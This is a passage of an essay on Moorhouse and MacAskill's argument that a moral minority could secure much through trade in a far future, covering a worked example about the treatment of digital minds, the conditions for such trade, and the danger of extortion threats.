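Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if a settlement did hold, a minority who cared about morality could achieve a great deal through trade, even if most people cared little about it. They give the example of a rich man who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He may end up with most of them despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have his money. A moral minority could do the same with whatever others value less than it does. People who want to protect nature might keep the Earth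 while people who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for.

Suppose a group that controls 1 percent of the world's resources wants decent treatment for digital minds. People who don't care either way control the other 99 percent, and decent treatment would cost them 0.4 percent of the total. The minority offers them 0.5 percent. They accept and come out 0.1 percent ahead, and the minority has spent half its wealth to change how everyone treats digital minds. William Wilberforce's supporters in the British Parliament could not make a similar deal, because they had no votes they were willing to trade.

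Trade works this well only under certain conditions:

- The two sides must want different things. A person who wants to worship one god and a person who wants to worship another have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.
- Their wants must be possible to satisfy. If everybody wants as many galaxies as possible, each galaxy that one group gets is a loss to another.
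- Contracts must hold, and power must be spread widely enough that some of the people who hold it have good moral aims.
- The majority must not be able to ban what the minority values most.

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. Even so, he guesses that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

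Trade also pays wrongdoers. When Parliament freed the slaves, it compensated only the owners, because they had something to give up. A bargain between the powerful can help those who have nothing to offer only if one of the parties cares about them enough to pay.

The worst problem is threats. Once people know that the minority will pay 0.5 percent to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, someone who never meant to create any could build thousands and threaten to torture them. If the minority pays, it gets only what it would have had without the threat. If it refuses, the blackmailer has a reason to carry out the threat, so that others will believe the next one. Something similar may have happened in Sudan in the 1990s, when a Christian charity bought the freedom of thousands of enslaved people. UNICEF and other critics objected that the payments could encourage raiders to capture more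 people.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a few executed threats could cancel much of the good that trade achieved, especially if great suffering matters more than great happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. People with good aims are also less likely to make threats, so they could lose most of their wealth to those who do. A world government could outlaw such extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all the parties would accept the law or that it would last. The groups with the most to gain from threats would have to agree to it.
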